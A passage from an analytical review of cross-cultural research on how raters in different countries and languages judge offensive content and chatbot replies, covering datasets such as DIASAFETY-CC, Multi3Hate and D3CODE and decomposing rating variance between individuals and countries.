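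Another of their models weakens the harm explanation. It leaves out the round and uses experts' ratings of how harmful each conversation was. If sensitivity to harm explained the jump, South Asian raters should react much more strongly than White raters to the worst conversations. The model gives only a 72% probability that this difference is large enough to matter. None of this establishes a country effect, particularly since DICES-350 had only 21 Asian raters of any origin after exclusions.

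The age results are even harder to use because Homan and colleagues describe them inconsistently. They report in one passage that each older generation gives about 35% fewer "safe" ratings, but say in their discussion that younger raters call more replies unsafe.

Research on AI images has also compared raters by ethnicity instead of country. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people to rate the harmfulness of 1,000 images together with the prompts that had produced them. They balanced the pool across 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, but not by country. A randomly chosen Black rater had a 57% chance of giving a higher score for personal harm than a randomly chosen White rater, where 50% would mean no difference. South Asian raters agreed with one another only 1.04 times as much as they agreed with everyone else. Because the South Asian group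 may include residents of several countries, this figure reveals little about how much raters in India agree with one another.

### The relabelling of DIASAFETY

Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar, in *DIASAFETY-CC*, made country the main comparison and found a much larger difference than any study of posts had. They had three Nigerians and three Indians relabel every reply in 1,095 short English dialogues from the existing DIASAFETY dataset, each consisting of one message and one reply. The number of replies labelled unsafe rose from 501 under the original labels, which the paper attributes to raters from Western culture, to 959 under the new ones.

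| Category of reply | Replies | Unsafe, original labels | Unsafe, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice that only a professional should give | 259 | 36% | 81% |
| Agreement with a toxic message | 294 | 49% | 80% |
| Ignoring a risk | 193 | 49% | 89% |
| Biased opinion | 221 | 44% | 99% |
| Offending the user | 128 | 55% | 96% |
| All | 1,095 | 46% | 88% |

The percentages that Ajayi and colleagues report work out to 475 replies changing from safe to unsafe and only 17 from unsafe to safe. If the two sets of raters had merely been inconsistent, many more replies should have changed from unsafe to safe.

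### Six reasons for one label

Unlike the original raters, the new raters had to write a short reason for each label. In one dialogue, the user argues against abortion by asking who else is biologically human but does not deserve the right to life, and suggests Jews, gays and Black people. The reply is, "Pregnant women according to anti abortion advocates." The original label was "safe", but all six new raters chose "unsafe".

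An American who follows the abortion debate would read the reply as a sarcastic rebuttal that turns the user's question round to accuse the other side of valuing pregnant women's lives too little. On that reading, the chatbot corrected the user, though not politely. But an Indian rater wrote that the bot "didn't oppose the user's biased opinion", and a Nigerian rater wrote that it did not address the harmful stereotype. To them, the chatbot had failed to object when the user listed groups of people as possibly undeserving of life.

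Ajayi and colleagues conclude that the raters missed the sarcasm, but that can't be true of all six. Another of the Nigerians recognised it and still thought the reply unsafe, writing that the "sarcastic response can upset people". The label "unsafe" therefore covers at least two objections, that the chatbot was too hurtful and that it was not critical enough. To fix the reply, a developer would need to know which objection the raters had.

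A second Indian rater wrote that the bot should have made the user realise how sensitive the context was, and gave the identical sentence as the reason in another dialogue, about a racist killing. The rater seems to have been applying a general rule that a chatbot must challenge a biased message before doing anything else, more than reacting to either reply. The guideline classes agreeing with a toxic message as unsafe but doesn't cover keeping quiet about one, so raters who share a guideline may still need a rule about silence. Ajayi and colleagues found the same reasoning in dialogues where the user had sworn and the bot had answered inoffensively. They suggest that some cultures expect people to address bad behaviour instead of tactfully ignoring it. This is plausible, but they didn't ask the raters where the expectation came from.

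The researchers also say some of the differences arise because many non-Western cultures do not accept gun ownership, abortion or same-sex relationships. The raters' explanations printed in the paper give this little support. The paper's example, the racist killing, involves a rifle, but the six raters wrote about bias, stereotypes and justified violence, and none mentioned gun ownership.

### How well the DIASAFETY-CC result holds up

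Some of the gap might come from how Ajayi and colleagues counted votes. They labelled a reply unsafe if at least three of the six raters called it unsafe, so a tie counted as unsafe. The Nigerian majority and the Indian majority both chose "unsafe" on 795 replies (72.6%), so each of those had at least four unsafe votes. At most 164 of the 959 replies labelled unsafe were therefore ties. Even if every tie had counted as safe, at least 72.6% of all replies would still have been labelled unsafe, compared with 46% in the original.

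Another possible explanation is that people did not produce all of the original labels. Classifiers labelled two of DIASAFETY's five categories, professional advice and agreement with a toxic message, and human raters checked 200 samples. These two categories contain 553 replies, half of the total. One reply answers a question about whether to take steroids for a type of pneumonia. The bot says it is "not sure" but warns that without them the user's blood pressure will skyrocket. The guideline counts statements reserved for health professionals as unsafe, so raters who object to this reply may be applying the guideline more carefully than the classifier did.

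Yet removing the two categories makes the gap bigger. In the remaining three, the unsafe share rose from 49% in the original labels to 95% in the new ones, a difference of 46 percentage points. In the two categories that used classifiers, it rose from 43% to 81%, or 38 points. Classifier errors may explain particular labels, but they can't be the main reason for the overall result.

The small number of raters is a much more serious weakness. Three people represent Nigeria and three represent India, and two votes out of three decide each country's label. Two strict raters in each group would be enough to account for the 795 replies that both countries' majorities called unsafe. All six were unpaid volunteers with university degrees who had answered a call on a mailing list or worked on earlier labelling projects. Four lived outside their country of birth, though none had done so for more than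 five years.

The Nigerians did not agree with one another closely enough to suggest a shared national standard. Their kappa was 0.19, compared with 0.42 for the Indians. If each Nigerian called three-quarters of the replies unsafe, a kappa of 0.19 would mean that any two of them disagreed on about 30% of the replies. Three other Nigerians could have produced quite different labels.

The two sets of raters also did different tasks. Ajayi and colleagues trained each volunteer one-to-one, giving them practice dialogues to label and feedback on their labels. They told them that "The statement is offensive" was not a valid reason, because it didn't distinguish the user from the bot. At the volunteers' suggestion, they changed the headings "Prompt" and "Response" to "User Prompt" and "Bot Response". All of this draws attention to the bot's duties, and people may expect a bot to correct a user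 when they wouldn't expect it of a person. Results from DICES-350 hint that training matters. Its in-house safety experts, who write guidelines themselves, called 30% of the conversations unsafe that a majority of ordinary American raters called safe, and the reverse happened with 4%.

The study had no new Western panel that went through the same training, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the procedure. The best outside support for the result comes from D3CODE, whose Indian and Sub-Saharan African raters were also stricter than its Western ones. This makes the direction of the result believable, but D3CODE's regional gaps were small, so nationality is unlikely to account for most of the rise from 46% to 88%.

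### Disabled people's ratings in the United States and India

Raters in one country can also be stricter about some comments and more lenient about others, which a comparison of overall strictness can hide. In *Disability Across Cultures*, Phutane and Vashistha (2025) recruited 130 disabled people in the United States and 45 in India to rate a set of 100 comments from 0 to 10 on how toxic and how ableist (prejudiced against disabled people) they were. People wrote the comments, so the study did not test AI output, although the researchers also had language models score them. The study is still relevant because the comments include compliments and advice, which chatbots produce far more often than slurs.

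On average, the Indian participants rated the 85 ableist comments as more toxic than the US participants did (7.13 compared with 6.55) and more ableist (6.97 compared with 6.47), but the pattern was different for individual comments.

| Comment | Ableism score, India | Ableism score, United States |
|---|---|---|
| All people with disabilities are defective | 9.56 | 9.11 |
| Are you sure your partner loves you? | 8.13 | 0.67 |
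| The writer found a charity event for the reader's disability motivating | 2.80 | 5.78 |
| People with ADHD are superheroes who accomplish things all the time | 2.40 | 6.89 |
| It's amazing how positive you are! | 1.63 | 5.28 |

Both groups condemned the open insult. American participants found the question about a partner rude but not ableist, since anyone could be asked it. Indian participants connected it with the fear that a partner stays out of pity. Americans objected more to the compliments than Indians did. They called them controlling or passive-aggressive, in line with an argument in the disability movement that such praise treats ordinary life as a feat. Indian participants mostly took the compliments as encouragement and judged them by the speaker's intention. One wrote, "sometimes I do want to be commended for being 'positive.'"

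Indian raters would flag fewer compliments than the other group, even though the averages alone would lead a client to expect them to flag more comments of every kind. Across all the comments, the two groups' ableism scores had a correlation of 0.55 (1 would mean that they ranked the comments identically), so the groups often disagreed about which comments were worse.

Phutane and Vashistha chose the examples after seeing the results, and each comment had only three to five ratings, so the gap of more than seven points over the partner question may partly reflect who happened to answer. The same pattern appeared across several compliments, with similar explanations, which is better evidence than any single score. For the English comments, they recruited through Prolific in both countries, which avoids CREHate's problem of using a different platform for Singapore. They describe the results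 less carefully, writing that Indian participants who welcome a compliment are "overlooking" its dismissive tone, which assumes that the American reading is correct.

They also translated the comments into Hindi, once with the polite word for "you" and once with the familiar one, and found no significant difference between Indian participants' ratings of the English and Hindi versions. The choice of "you" may have mattered more. A question about why they don't get better glasses sounded to participants like an intrusive stranger's in the polite form and a concerned friend's in the familiar form. Phutane and Vashistha report that participants found the familiar versions less toxic overall, but their test statistic, 1.86, is borderline by the usual standard. They recruited the Hindi raters through personal contacts, disability organisations and social media instead of Prolific, so the differences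 between the two groups of people could also have affected the comparison between languages.

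## Surveys and experiments that compare judgements across languages

People who read only Hindi or Arabic could not take part in D3CODE or CREHate, and neither experiment tested insults that exist only in those languages. Phutane and Vashistha let people judge comments in their own language on a small scale, using Hindi. Three larger projects have covered more languages, using descriptions of harmful posts, translated memes, and taboo words that native speakers supplied.

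### What translation changes

Suppose a researcher wants German raters to judge the comment "Typical. You people couldn't organise a queue." As with the Hindi comments, the translator first has to choose between a formal and a familiar "you". A plain German "you" would also lose the contempt in "you people", while "people like you" would keep it but make it more explicit. Either version could pass a check for accuracy.

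If German raters find a translated comment more offensive than British raters find the original, Germans may be stricter, or the translator may have sharpened the insult. An insult may also feel stronger in one language than in another, however good the translation. Each type of study leaves some of these explanations open.

| Who judges what | What may cause a difference |
|---|---|
| People in several countries judge the same English text | Country, or how well people read English |
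| People in several countries judge translations into their own languages | Country, language or the translator's choices |
| People in countries that share a language judge the same words | Country, including local meanings of a word |
| Bilingual people judge a text and its translation | Language or the translator's choices |

Any comparison of countries also depends on whom the researchers recruited in each.

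### How eight countries ranked types of harm

For *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam. Professional translators put the survey into each country's dominant language, including Hindi for India and Filipino for the Philippines.

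The participants imagined seeing examples of 66 types of harmful content, such as a post saying that people from a certain country are insects, rather than viewing real posts. Each person answered questions about 33 types, chosen at random, so about 100 people in each country rated each type. For each type, they typed in how much they would fine the person who posted it and how much Facebook should spend to remove it ahead of other content. The researchers rescaled each person's answers to the same range, averaged them, and used the averages to rank the types of content for each country.

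They used money as the measure because ordinary rating scales have a maximum score. On a five-point scale of how upsetting the content was, Americans' average score for child exploitation imagery was less than twice their score for clickbait, but when measured in money, the average for child exploitation imagery was almost 15 times the average for clickbait.

People may also differ in how much they like fines as a remedy. The University of Michigan's *More harm perceived globally regarding online harassment* describes a separate survey in which people in most countries outside the United States preferred monetary compensation and apologies, and were less keen on removing content. The rescaling corrects for a general liking for fines, but not for a belief that fines suit some harms better than others.

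No two countries produced the same ranking, but all the rankings were broadly similar. Correlations ranged from 0.63 for Egypt and Vietnam to 0.89 for India and the Philippines. Every country ranked clickbait last or second to last. The table shows the median rank of the harms in five of the researchers' nine categories, where 1 is the most severe and 66 the least.

| Category | United States | India | Philippines | Egypt | Turkey |
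|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to vulnerable groups, such as children | 5.5 | 13 | 9 | 18.5 | 9 |
| Mass-scale harm, such as terrorism | 27 | 20 | 18 | 15 | 42 |
| Violence | 23 | 43 | 46 | 43 | 41 |
| Sexual content | 32 | 30.5 | 32 | 21.5 | 37.5 |
| Platform abuse and spam | 59.5 | 57.5 | 57.5 | 61.5 | 61.5 |

Countries disagreed most about the sexualisation of minors and the depiction of self-injury. For each, the highest and lowest rankings were 45 places apart. The gap was at least 33 places for 18 of the 66 types of content.

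Jiang and colleagues conclude that countries agree about the most and least severe harms and disagree about those in between. This is partly arithmetic, because a harm can only come last overall if nearly every country ranks it near the bottom, but it can end up in the middle if some countries rank it high and others low.

Chance also affects the middle ranks more. The researchers fitted each country's results to the curve y = Ae^(kx), where y is severity and x is the rank counted from the bottom. For the United States, k was 0.029, so neighbouring harms differed in severity by only about 3%, and a harm could easily have moved several places if a different 100 people had rated it. A move of 45 places would mean that severity had changed by a factor of more than three, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

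India's k was 0.015, the lowest of the eight. On India's fitted curve, the worst harm was about 2.7 times as severe as the mildest, compared with about 6.6 times on the United States curve. Because every participant's answers filled the same range, India's flatter curve probably means that Indian participants disagreed more with one another about which harms were worst, or that more of them answered carelessly.

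The researchers also sorted the countries into five clusters, but the evidence for these is weak. The Philippines and the United States are in different clusters even though their correlation (0.84) is higher than that between Vietnam and Indonesia (0.81), which share a cluster.

All 66 types of harm in the survey come from the rules of social media platforms, which Jiang and colleagues say reflect an American perspective. They warn that people elsewhere may not recognise some of these harms, and may experience others that the list leaves out. Better wording in translation couldn't fix this, because the rankings would still show how people in eight countries order a largely American list, which may not include what they would consider worst.

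### The same memes in five languages

In *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) asked raters to judge actual memes (pictures with a caption printed on them). They collected English memes from a website and used Google Translate to translate the captions into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin. Two native speakers of each language, who were also fluent in English, checked and corrected the translations. The final set has 300 memes, each available in all five languages with the same picture.

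The researchers left out captions that relied on wordplay, which are hard to translate. This made the versions more comparable but removed some of the insults most closely tied to one language. Because every meme was first written in English, the experiment can't show how Americans would judge a meme written in Hindi.

Bui and colleagues recruited 445 raters in the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China, all through Prolific, which avoided CREHate's problem of using different platforms. Raters read a definition of hate speech and some examples in their own language. At least five people from each country then labelled each meme. The team compared the countries' majority labels with those of randomly mixed groups, as Lee and colleagues had done for CREHate.

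| Panels compared | Memes with the same label |
|---|---|
| Random mixed groups | 79% |
| United States and Germany | 78% |
| Average pair of countries | 74% |
| Germany and India | about 68% |
| United States and India | 67% |

(The figure for Germany and India is worked out from its distance from the random average.)

In seven of the ten pairs of countries, raters agreed significantly less than the random groups did, and the other three pairs all included Germany. American and Indian raters gave different labels to about 99 of the 300 memes, compared with about 63 for two random groups.

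As in CREHate, most of the disagreement remained when raters were grouped at random instead of by country, but country mattered more here. Agreement between the average pair of countries was 5 percentage points lower than agreement between random groups, compared with about 2 points lower in CREHate. The wider gap could come from the choice of countries, the choice of memes or the translations. The experiment can't separate these because each country's raters saw the memes only in their own language.

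The Indian panel's low agreement with the other panels is not mainly due to disagreement among Indian raters. Indian raters agreed with one another slightly more than Mexican raters did (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.40 in India and 0.39 in Mexico), yet the Mexican and German panels were one of the three pairs that agreed about as well as random groups.

Agreement between countries was highest on memes about religion, at 78% on average, and lowest on those about transgender people, at 61%. The United States and China agreed on only 42% of the memes about transgender people, but this was a small sample, with agreement on 8 of 19 memes.

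### Why American and Indian raters differed

German raters were the only national group in which a majority called the meme captioned "just in time for new year in cologne" hate speech. On New Year's Eve 2015, Cologne recorded about 1,200 criminal complaints, nearly half of them for sexual offences, which set off an argument about refugee policy. Even a perfect translation of the caption may not tell a reader in Mexico what it refers to.

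To find out how much of the disagreement came from language, Bui and colleagues asked seven Hindi–English bilinguals to explain memes on which American and Indian raters had differed. All seven had been born in one of the two countries and lived in the other. The researchers sorted their answers into themes. They attributed 84.6% of the cases to cultural factors, such as social norms or stereotypes that don't exist in India, 10.3% to ambiguity, and 5.2% to language errors.

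One bilingual person said that Americans might think a meme mocked immigrants or people of colour, but that brown people are not a marginalised group in India. Another said that fathers in India are expected to discipline their children, so a meme that many Americans would accept could insult an Indian father.

These explanations are plausible, but the percentages probably overstate the role of culture. If two random groups differ on 21% of memes, and Americans and Indians on 33%, a large share of the American–Indian mismatches would probably have occurred without any cultural difference. The bilinguals knew that the two countries had disagreed and had to say why. People can usually think of a cultural reason when asked for one, even if the real reason is that a single rater changed the majority. The low figure for language errors is more convincing, since bilinguals should be good at noticing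 a bad translation, but it doesn't rule out smaller changes in tone.

### Where the English-only results hold up

American raters labelled 51% of the memes as hate speech, while Indian raters, who read them in Hindi, labelled 60%. Indians also gave higher offensiveness ratings than North Americans in D3CODE, where they read English.

The results for China conflict. Chinese raters gave some of the lowest average offensiveness ratings in D3CODE, but those in Multi3Hate labelled 63% of the memes as hate speech, more than any other country's raters. Language might explain the difference, since the Chinese raters read English in D3CODE and Mandarin in Multi3Hate, but the two experiments also used different material and asked different questions. D3CODE's Chinese raters were also mostly older than Multi3Hate's, 60% of whom were in their twenties. It would be unwise to describe Chinese raters as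 strict or lenient until similar groups of them have rated the same items in English and Mandarin.

The two experiments also differ on which topics divide countries. Memes about religion produced the most agreement between countries, but in D3CODE, comments about Christians, Jews and Muslims were among those on which the regions' majorities differed more. Both experiments found a lot of disagreement about transgender people.

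### Taboo words that people listed themselves

In *Taboo language across the globe*, Sulpizio, Günther and colleagues (2024) avoided translation by asking 1,046 people in 17 countries to write down every taboo word they could think of in their native language. This gave them lists in 13 languages. They then had people rate the words that at least 3% of participants in a sample had listed, mixed with ordinary words.

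Raters saw six words at a time and picked the most and least offensive. Each word appeared in 30 different sets, and a program turned the choices into a score between 0 and 1 for each word. Nobody could give every word a high score, so this method reduces the effect of response style. The scores show which kinds of words people in each country consider the worst, but they can't show whether Thais are stricter than Finns, because each score only ranks a word within its own list. A Thai word with a score of 0.9 isn't necessarily as offensive as a Finnish word with the same score.

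| Kind of word | Where it was among the most taboo or offensive |
|---|---|
| Sexual words, especially about women's bodies or female relatives | Virtually everywhere; dominant in the East Asian, Slavic and Spanish-speaking samples |
| Slurs about race, gender or sexual orientation | Most samples; especially prominent in English-speaking and Central European countries |
| Words for disabled people | Most languages |
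| Death wishes | Australia, Belgium, Spain and Cantonese speakers in China |
| Political labels such as "Nazi" | Germany, France, Italy and the United States |
| Blasphemy | Italy only |

Even among countries where slurs are taboo, their targets differ. The worst words included slurs for Mexicans in the United States, Pakistanis in Britain and Arabs in Belgium. CREHate's Singaporean and American raters may have had trouble with an Australian slur because people learn the slurs used around them. Translating an American list of slurs would therefore miss many that matter elsewhere.

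The categories are a rough guide, because no one on the project spoke all 13 languages and the researchers relied on English translations to compare the lists. The instructions also gave examples of insults and slurs but none of blasphemy, so people may have listed fewer blasphemies. Sulpizio and colleagues think this had little effect, because people also listed kinds of words that weren't in the examples. None of the samples came from India, Kenya or the Philippines.

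Five of the countries supplied English lists and two supplied Spanish ones, so the researchers could compare some words across countries within the same language. Offensiveness scores from any two English-speaking countries correlated above 0.70. Across the whole study, scores from two random halves of the same country's raters correlated at only about 0.87, so part of the difference between countries is noise. Some words still stood out, such as "maricón", a slur for gay men, which was more offensive in Spain than in Chile, though about equally taboo in both.

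"Taboo" here means unacceptable in most social situations, whereas "offensive" means that the rater personally finds the word offensive. The two scores had an average correlation of 0.71, so a client who asks raters what offends them may get different labels from one who asks what their society finds unacceptable.

*SeeGULL Multilingual* (2024), a dataset of stereotypes in many languages, also separates country from language for three of them. People in two regions labelled the stereotypes in Spanish, Portuguese and Bengali.

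### Judging in a first and a second language

When the same person judges a text in two languages, differences between people can't explain the result. The closest example to a labelling task is *Second Language as an Exemptor from Sociocultural Norms. Emotion-Related Language Choice Revisited*, an experiment in which Polish students who also spoke English translated equally offensive texts from one language into the other and rated how offensive the texts were. The students found it easier to use slurs against social groups in English, their second language, than in Polish. There was no such difference for general swearwords, which suggests that their reluctance in Polish came more from social norms than from the emotional force of their native language.

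Translators may soften slurs against social groups when they translate a dataset into their native language. For Multi3Hate, Google Translate produced the first drafts of the captions, and native speakers of each language corrected them. Starting from machine drafts may have limited any softening, but nobody measured it.

Other experiments tested reactions to words or norms instead of posts. *Swearing, Euphemisms, and Linguistic Relativity* describes work by Harris and colleagues, who measured tiny changes in sweating and found that Turkish speakers reacted more strongly to taboo words in Turkish than in English. As an example of matched English and Turkish terms, the paper gives "oral sex" and the Turkish word for masturbation. If other pairs also differed this much in meaning, the stronger reactions may partly reflect the choice of words.

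In *Foreign cultural norms are better accepted in the second language*, Hu, Casaponsa and colleagues (2025) found that bilinguals were more tolerant of a foreign culture's norms when using their second language. But the evidence on taboo words is mixed. *Social acquisition context matters* cites earlier studies in which people processed taboo words as quickly and accurately in their second language as in their first. Its own American participants were slower with British taboo words than with American ones, though both were in English. Familiarity with a word may matter as much as the language it belongs to.

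D3CODE's Egyptian and Brazilian raters judged comments in English more strictly than North Americans did. If reading in a second language does weaken people's reactions, they would probably have rated the same comments as even more offensive in Arabic and Portuguese, so this effect can't explain the difference and may have hidden part of it. Phutane and Vashistha's Indian participants, however, gave similar ratings to comments in English and Hindi, though different people rated each version.

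## How much of the disagreement country explains, and why

In almost every experiment that compared countries, raters from the same country also disagreed with one another a great deal. A client deciding where to hire raters needs to know how much of the disagreement comes from differences between countries rather than between individuals, and what causes the country differences. If people in two countries hold different values, the client has to choose whose judgement to follow. If raters don't know a slur, a glossary may be enough. If people in one country tend to pick high numbers whatever they are rating, their ratings may be a poor measure of how offensive the comments are.

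### Dividing up the spread in ratings

Statisticians measure spread by variance, the average squared distance from the mean, because they can split it into parts that add up to the total. Suppose four people rate the same comments and their average ratings are as follows.

| Rater | Country | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.5 |
| 2 | A | 1.5 |
| 3 | B | 0.7 |
| 4 | B | 1.7 |

The overall average is 1.1. The raters are 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 away from it, so the variance is 0.26. The two countries' averages, 1.0 and 1.2, are each 0.1 from the overall average, so the variance between countries is 0.01. Each rater is 0.5 from their own country's average, so the variance within countries is 0.25. Country's variance share is therefore 0.01 out of 0.26, or about 4%, and the variance share of differences between individuals is the other 96%.

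In a real dataset, ratings also depend on the comment, so researchers fit a model with more parts:

rating = baseline + region + country + rater + comment + remainder

Davani and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to D3CODE's ratings, which run from 0 to 4. The last column below shows their shares in rating points, assuming an overall standard deviation of 1.3, about the middle of the figures for individual regions.

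| Source of variance | Share | Approximate standard deviation, in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Individual rater | 39.5% | 0.82 |
| Country | 2.9% | 0.22 |
| Region | 0.7% | 0.11 |
| Comments and everything else | 56.9% | 0.98 |

On these figures, two people from the same country would typically differ by about 0.9 points in overall strictness, and two countries in the same region by about 0.25. Differences between individuals account for nearly 14 times as much variance as differences between countries, but this ratio exaggerates the contrast because variance is measured in squared units. In rating points, individuals vary a little under four times as much as countries.

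Salminen, Veronesi and colleagues (2018) had earlier asked crowdworkers from 50 countries to score the same social media comments for toxicity, in *Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, but More by Individual*. The 18,125 ratings also differed more between individuals than between countries, though the differences between countries were highly significant.

"Individual" here means everything about a rater except country and region. It includes temperament, but also religion, ethnicity and caste, which can be as cultural as nationality. D3CODE counts India's 444 raters as one country, so any difference between Hindus and Muslims, or between Kerala and Punjab, adds to the individual share.

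The country share, by contrast, can understate the effect of country, because it measures only how strict a country's raters are overall. When they are stricter than other raters on some comments and more lenient on others, as Phutane and Vashistha's Indian participants were, a model like the one above counts the resulting disagreement in the remainder.

The shares of variance explained by comments, raters and countries all depend on which comments are chosen. Salminen, Almerekhi and colleagues (2019), in *Online hate ratings vary by extremes*, analysed 5,665 ratings of 1,133 comments and found that people agree more about comments at the ends of a hate scale than about those in the middle. In an ordinary collection, with fewer disputed comments than D3CODE, the comments would probably explain more of the variance, and raters and countries less.

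### Predicting one person's labels from a group

Because individuals vary so much, a national average is a poor guide to any one rater. The ecological fallacy is the assumption that what is true of a group's average is true of each member. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether knowing a rater's group helps a program predict that rater's labels.

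The researchers used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 people in the United States. Their program processed each comment with a language model shared by all raters, followed by a separate final layer for each person, trained only on that person's labels. They then inserted an extra layer for each gender, shared by everyone of that gender, and did the same for age, education and sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people among the groups at random, so the extra layers remained but no longer matched real demographic groups.

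Information about groups made no significant difference to the program's scores. For women's labels, the program scored 62.23 out of 100 without gender layers, 62.25 with them and 62.41 with random groups. For men's labels, the scores were 68.00, 67.66 and 67.63.

Groups may still matter. A group label would probably add very little here because the program already had about 22 labels per person, enough to show most of the differences in how strict people are. If D3CODE's variance shares applied here, chance and the particular comments a person received would contribute at most 56.9/22, or about 2.6, to the variance of raters' averages, compared with 43.1 from real differences between raters.

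A client who hasn't hired raters yet has no past labels from them and may know only their country. Orlikowski and colleagues accept that group attributes can help as a starting estimate, but all their raters lived in one country, so their experiment can't show whether nationality predicts labels better than gender or age does. In D3CODE, country and region account for 3.6 of the 43.1 points of variance between raters, or about 8% of the differences in strictness, so they tell a client only a little about a new rater.

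Other personal characteristics don't seem to explain much either. For *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system on a scale from 0 to 100. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance, or 6.9% when the researchers included combinations of traits. People with more experience of online abuse gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Features of the requests, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27%. Li and colleagues argue that the trait effects are systematic, and that they are small because most of the variation is between requests, which raters' traits can't explain.

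Their evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the model had no term for each rater's general strictness and so treated 150 ratings from one person as 150 separate pieces of evidence about that person's traits. With 100 raters, ten meaningless traits would on average appear to explain about a tenth of the differences between raters' averages. If those differences made up a fifth of the total variance, the traits would appear to explain 2% of the total, close to what Li and colleagues found. They didn't compare countries, so their results only suggest how hard it is to trace the large individual share to anything a client could look up about a rater.

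### Why a small share can bias a whole dataset

How much a 3.6% share of the variance matters depends on how the client recruits. Suppose all the raters come from one country and the client averages their ratings of each comment. Some raters are stricter than their compatriots and some are more lenient, so their personal differences partly cancel out. With n raters, the individual part of the variance shrinks from 39.5 to 39.5/n. The country and region parts stay at 3.6 because all the raters share the same national tendency. The individual part falls to 3.6 with about 11 raters.

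| Raters per comment, all from one country | Individual part | Country and region part | Country and region as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.5 | 3.6 | 8% |
| 3 | 13.2 | 3.6 | 21% |
| 5 | 7.9 | 3.6 | 31% |
| 11 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 50% |
| 50 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 82% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 90% |

This calculation assumes that raters judge independently, that people vary as much in one country as in another, and that the client averages scores instead of taking a majority vote. It also leaves out the remaining 56.9%. Part of that is the real difference between comments, which the client wants to measure, and part is noise that also shrinks as raters are added. If all of it were noise, the break-even point would be (39.5 + 56.9)/3.6, or about 27 raters, so the true figure is probably between 11 and 27. It could be lower, since the remainder also contains each country's particular reactions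 to particular comments, and adding raters from the same country doesn't average these out.

Few clients pay for 11 labels per comment. With three or five, the label on any one comment depends much more on who rated it than on their country. But a client with a large dataset may spread it over hundreds of people, and a model learns from all of their labels together. If 300 raters from one country share the work equally, the part of the dataset's overall strictness that comes from individual raters falls to about 0.13, and country and region account for 96% of the individual and geographic parts combined. Hiring another 300 people in the same country would make the dataset's average more stable but would not move it closer to the world average.

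The combined standard deviation for country and region is only about 0.25 rating points. If the client counts comments with an average rating of 2 or more as offensive, a shift of that size would not change the label on a comment averaging 3.5, but an upward shift would change the label on one averaging 1.9. The damage therefore depends on how many comments have averages near the cutoff. It also depends on who will use the system. If Brazilian raters label comments for a Brazilian website, the client may want the labels to reflect their national tendency.

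### Habits of answering and recruitment

Some of the 3.6% may reflect response style rather than what people find offensive. A response style is a habit of using a rating scale in a certain way whatever the item, such as choosing the extremes or staying near the middle. If the habit is more common in one country than another, it can look like a difference in values.

D3CODE gives some reason to suspect this. After rating the comments, people stated how far they agreed with 36 moral statements, and Davani and colleagues grouped the raters into six clusters by their answers. The cluster that agreed most with every kind of statement came mostly from the Indian Cultural Sphere, Sub-Saharan Africa and Arab Culture, three of the four regions with the stricter ratings. The cluster that agreed least came mostly from Western Europe, Oceania and the Sinosphere, three of the four more lenient regions.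 People in the first cluster may have stronger moral views of every kind and so take offence more easily, or they may just choose high numbers for both moral statements and rude comments.

D3CODE's check items removed anyone who avoids the bottom of the scale altogether, but it had no similar check at the top. Two people equally annoyed by a comment might give it a 4 and a 2. Researchers could include a few comments that almost everyone considers extremely offensive and see who avoids the top score. Subtracting each person's average from all their ratings would be easier, but it would remove real differences in strictness along with differences in how people use the scale.

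Response style, or how raters use a rating scale, can't explain all the disagreement between countries. CREHate's raters chose only between "hate" and "non-hate", and their labels still differed by country.

Differences in recruitment are harder to rule out. Davani and colleagues used one platform for all 21 countries, but a platform can attract different kinds of people in different countries. Men made up 70% of the Japanese raters and 37.5% of the Chinese ones. Only 13% of the Japanese raters were 30 or younger, compared with 74% of the Ghanaians. The researchers adjusted for age, gender and social status, but not for education, time spent abroad or practice at online surveys. Any of these could vary by country among people who read English well and join a survey panel.

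How often raters say they don't understand a comment also seems to depend on how they were recruited. In D3CODE, North Americans reported confusion most often, for 6% of comments, against 2% for Sub-Saharan Africans. In CREHate, Americans used a similar option, "I don't know", least often, for 2.7% of posts, against about 6% to 7% in each of the other four countries. Lee and colleagues recruited the Americans from Amazon Mechanical Turk's "Masters", workers with long experience of the platform, and suggest that such people avoid the option. They also warned all raters that using it repeatedly might get their work rejected. The two results probably differ because raters' answers depend partly on how safe they feel admitting confusion.

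If Sub-Saharan Africans in D3CODE were in fact as confused as North Americans, about 4% of their ratings would be guesses. Those guesses would have to average 2.5 points higher than their other ratings to raise the regional average by 0.1, so hidden confusion on this scale can't account for much of the difference between regions. But the calculation doesn't cover people who misread a comment without realizing it.

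### Care and purity

The 36 moral statements came from a standard questionnaire on moral foundations, or kinds of moral concern. It scores each person from 1 to 5 on care, equality, proportionality, authority, loyalty and purity. One statement about care is "Everyone should try to comfort people who are going through something hard." Purity covers concern about bodily and spiritual contamination. Davani and colleagues used these scores to test whether people in different regions rate comments differently because they hold different values.

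The researchers use mediation analysis, which has three steps. They first check that region predicts offensiveness ratings, then that it predicts the moral score. Finally, they put region and the moral score into one model to see how much of the regional difference in ratings the score accounts for. If Egyptians cared more about harm than Australians, and people who cared more also gave higher ratings, concern about harm would account for part of the gap between the two countries' ratings.

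Of the six moral foundations, only care and purity had significant mediating effects. Both effects were small, with absolute values of 0.034 for care and 0.007 for purity (the signs depend on how the regions are coded). If these are rating points, they are much smaller than the largest gap between regions, 0.39. Without the Chinese raters, the effects rise to 0.043 for care and 0.015 for purity. People with higher care scores gave higher offensiveness ratings except in the Sinosphere, where they gave lower ones. Davani and colleagues attribute this reversal to the Chinese data.

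They then asked whether a rater's own values matter more than the country's. They split each score into two parts:

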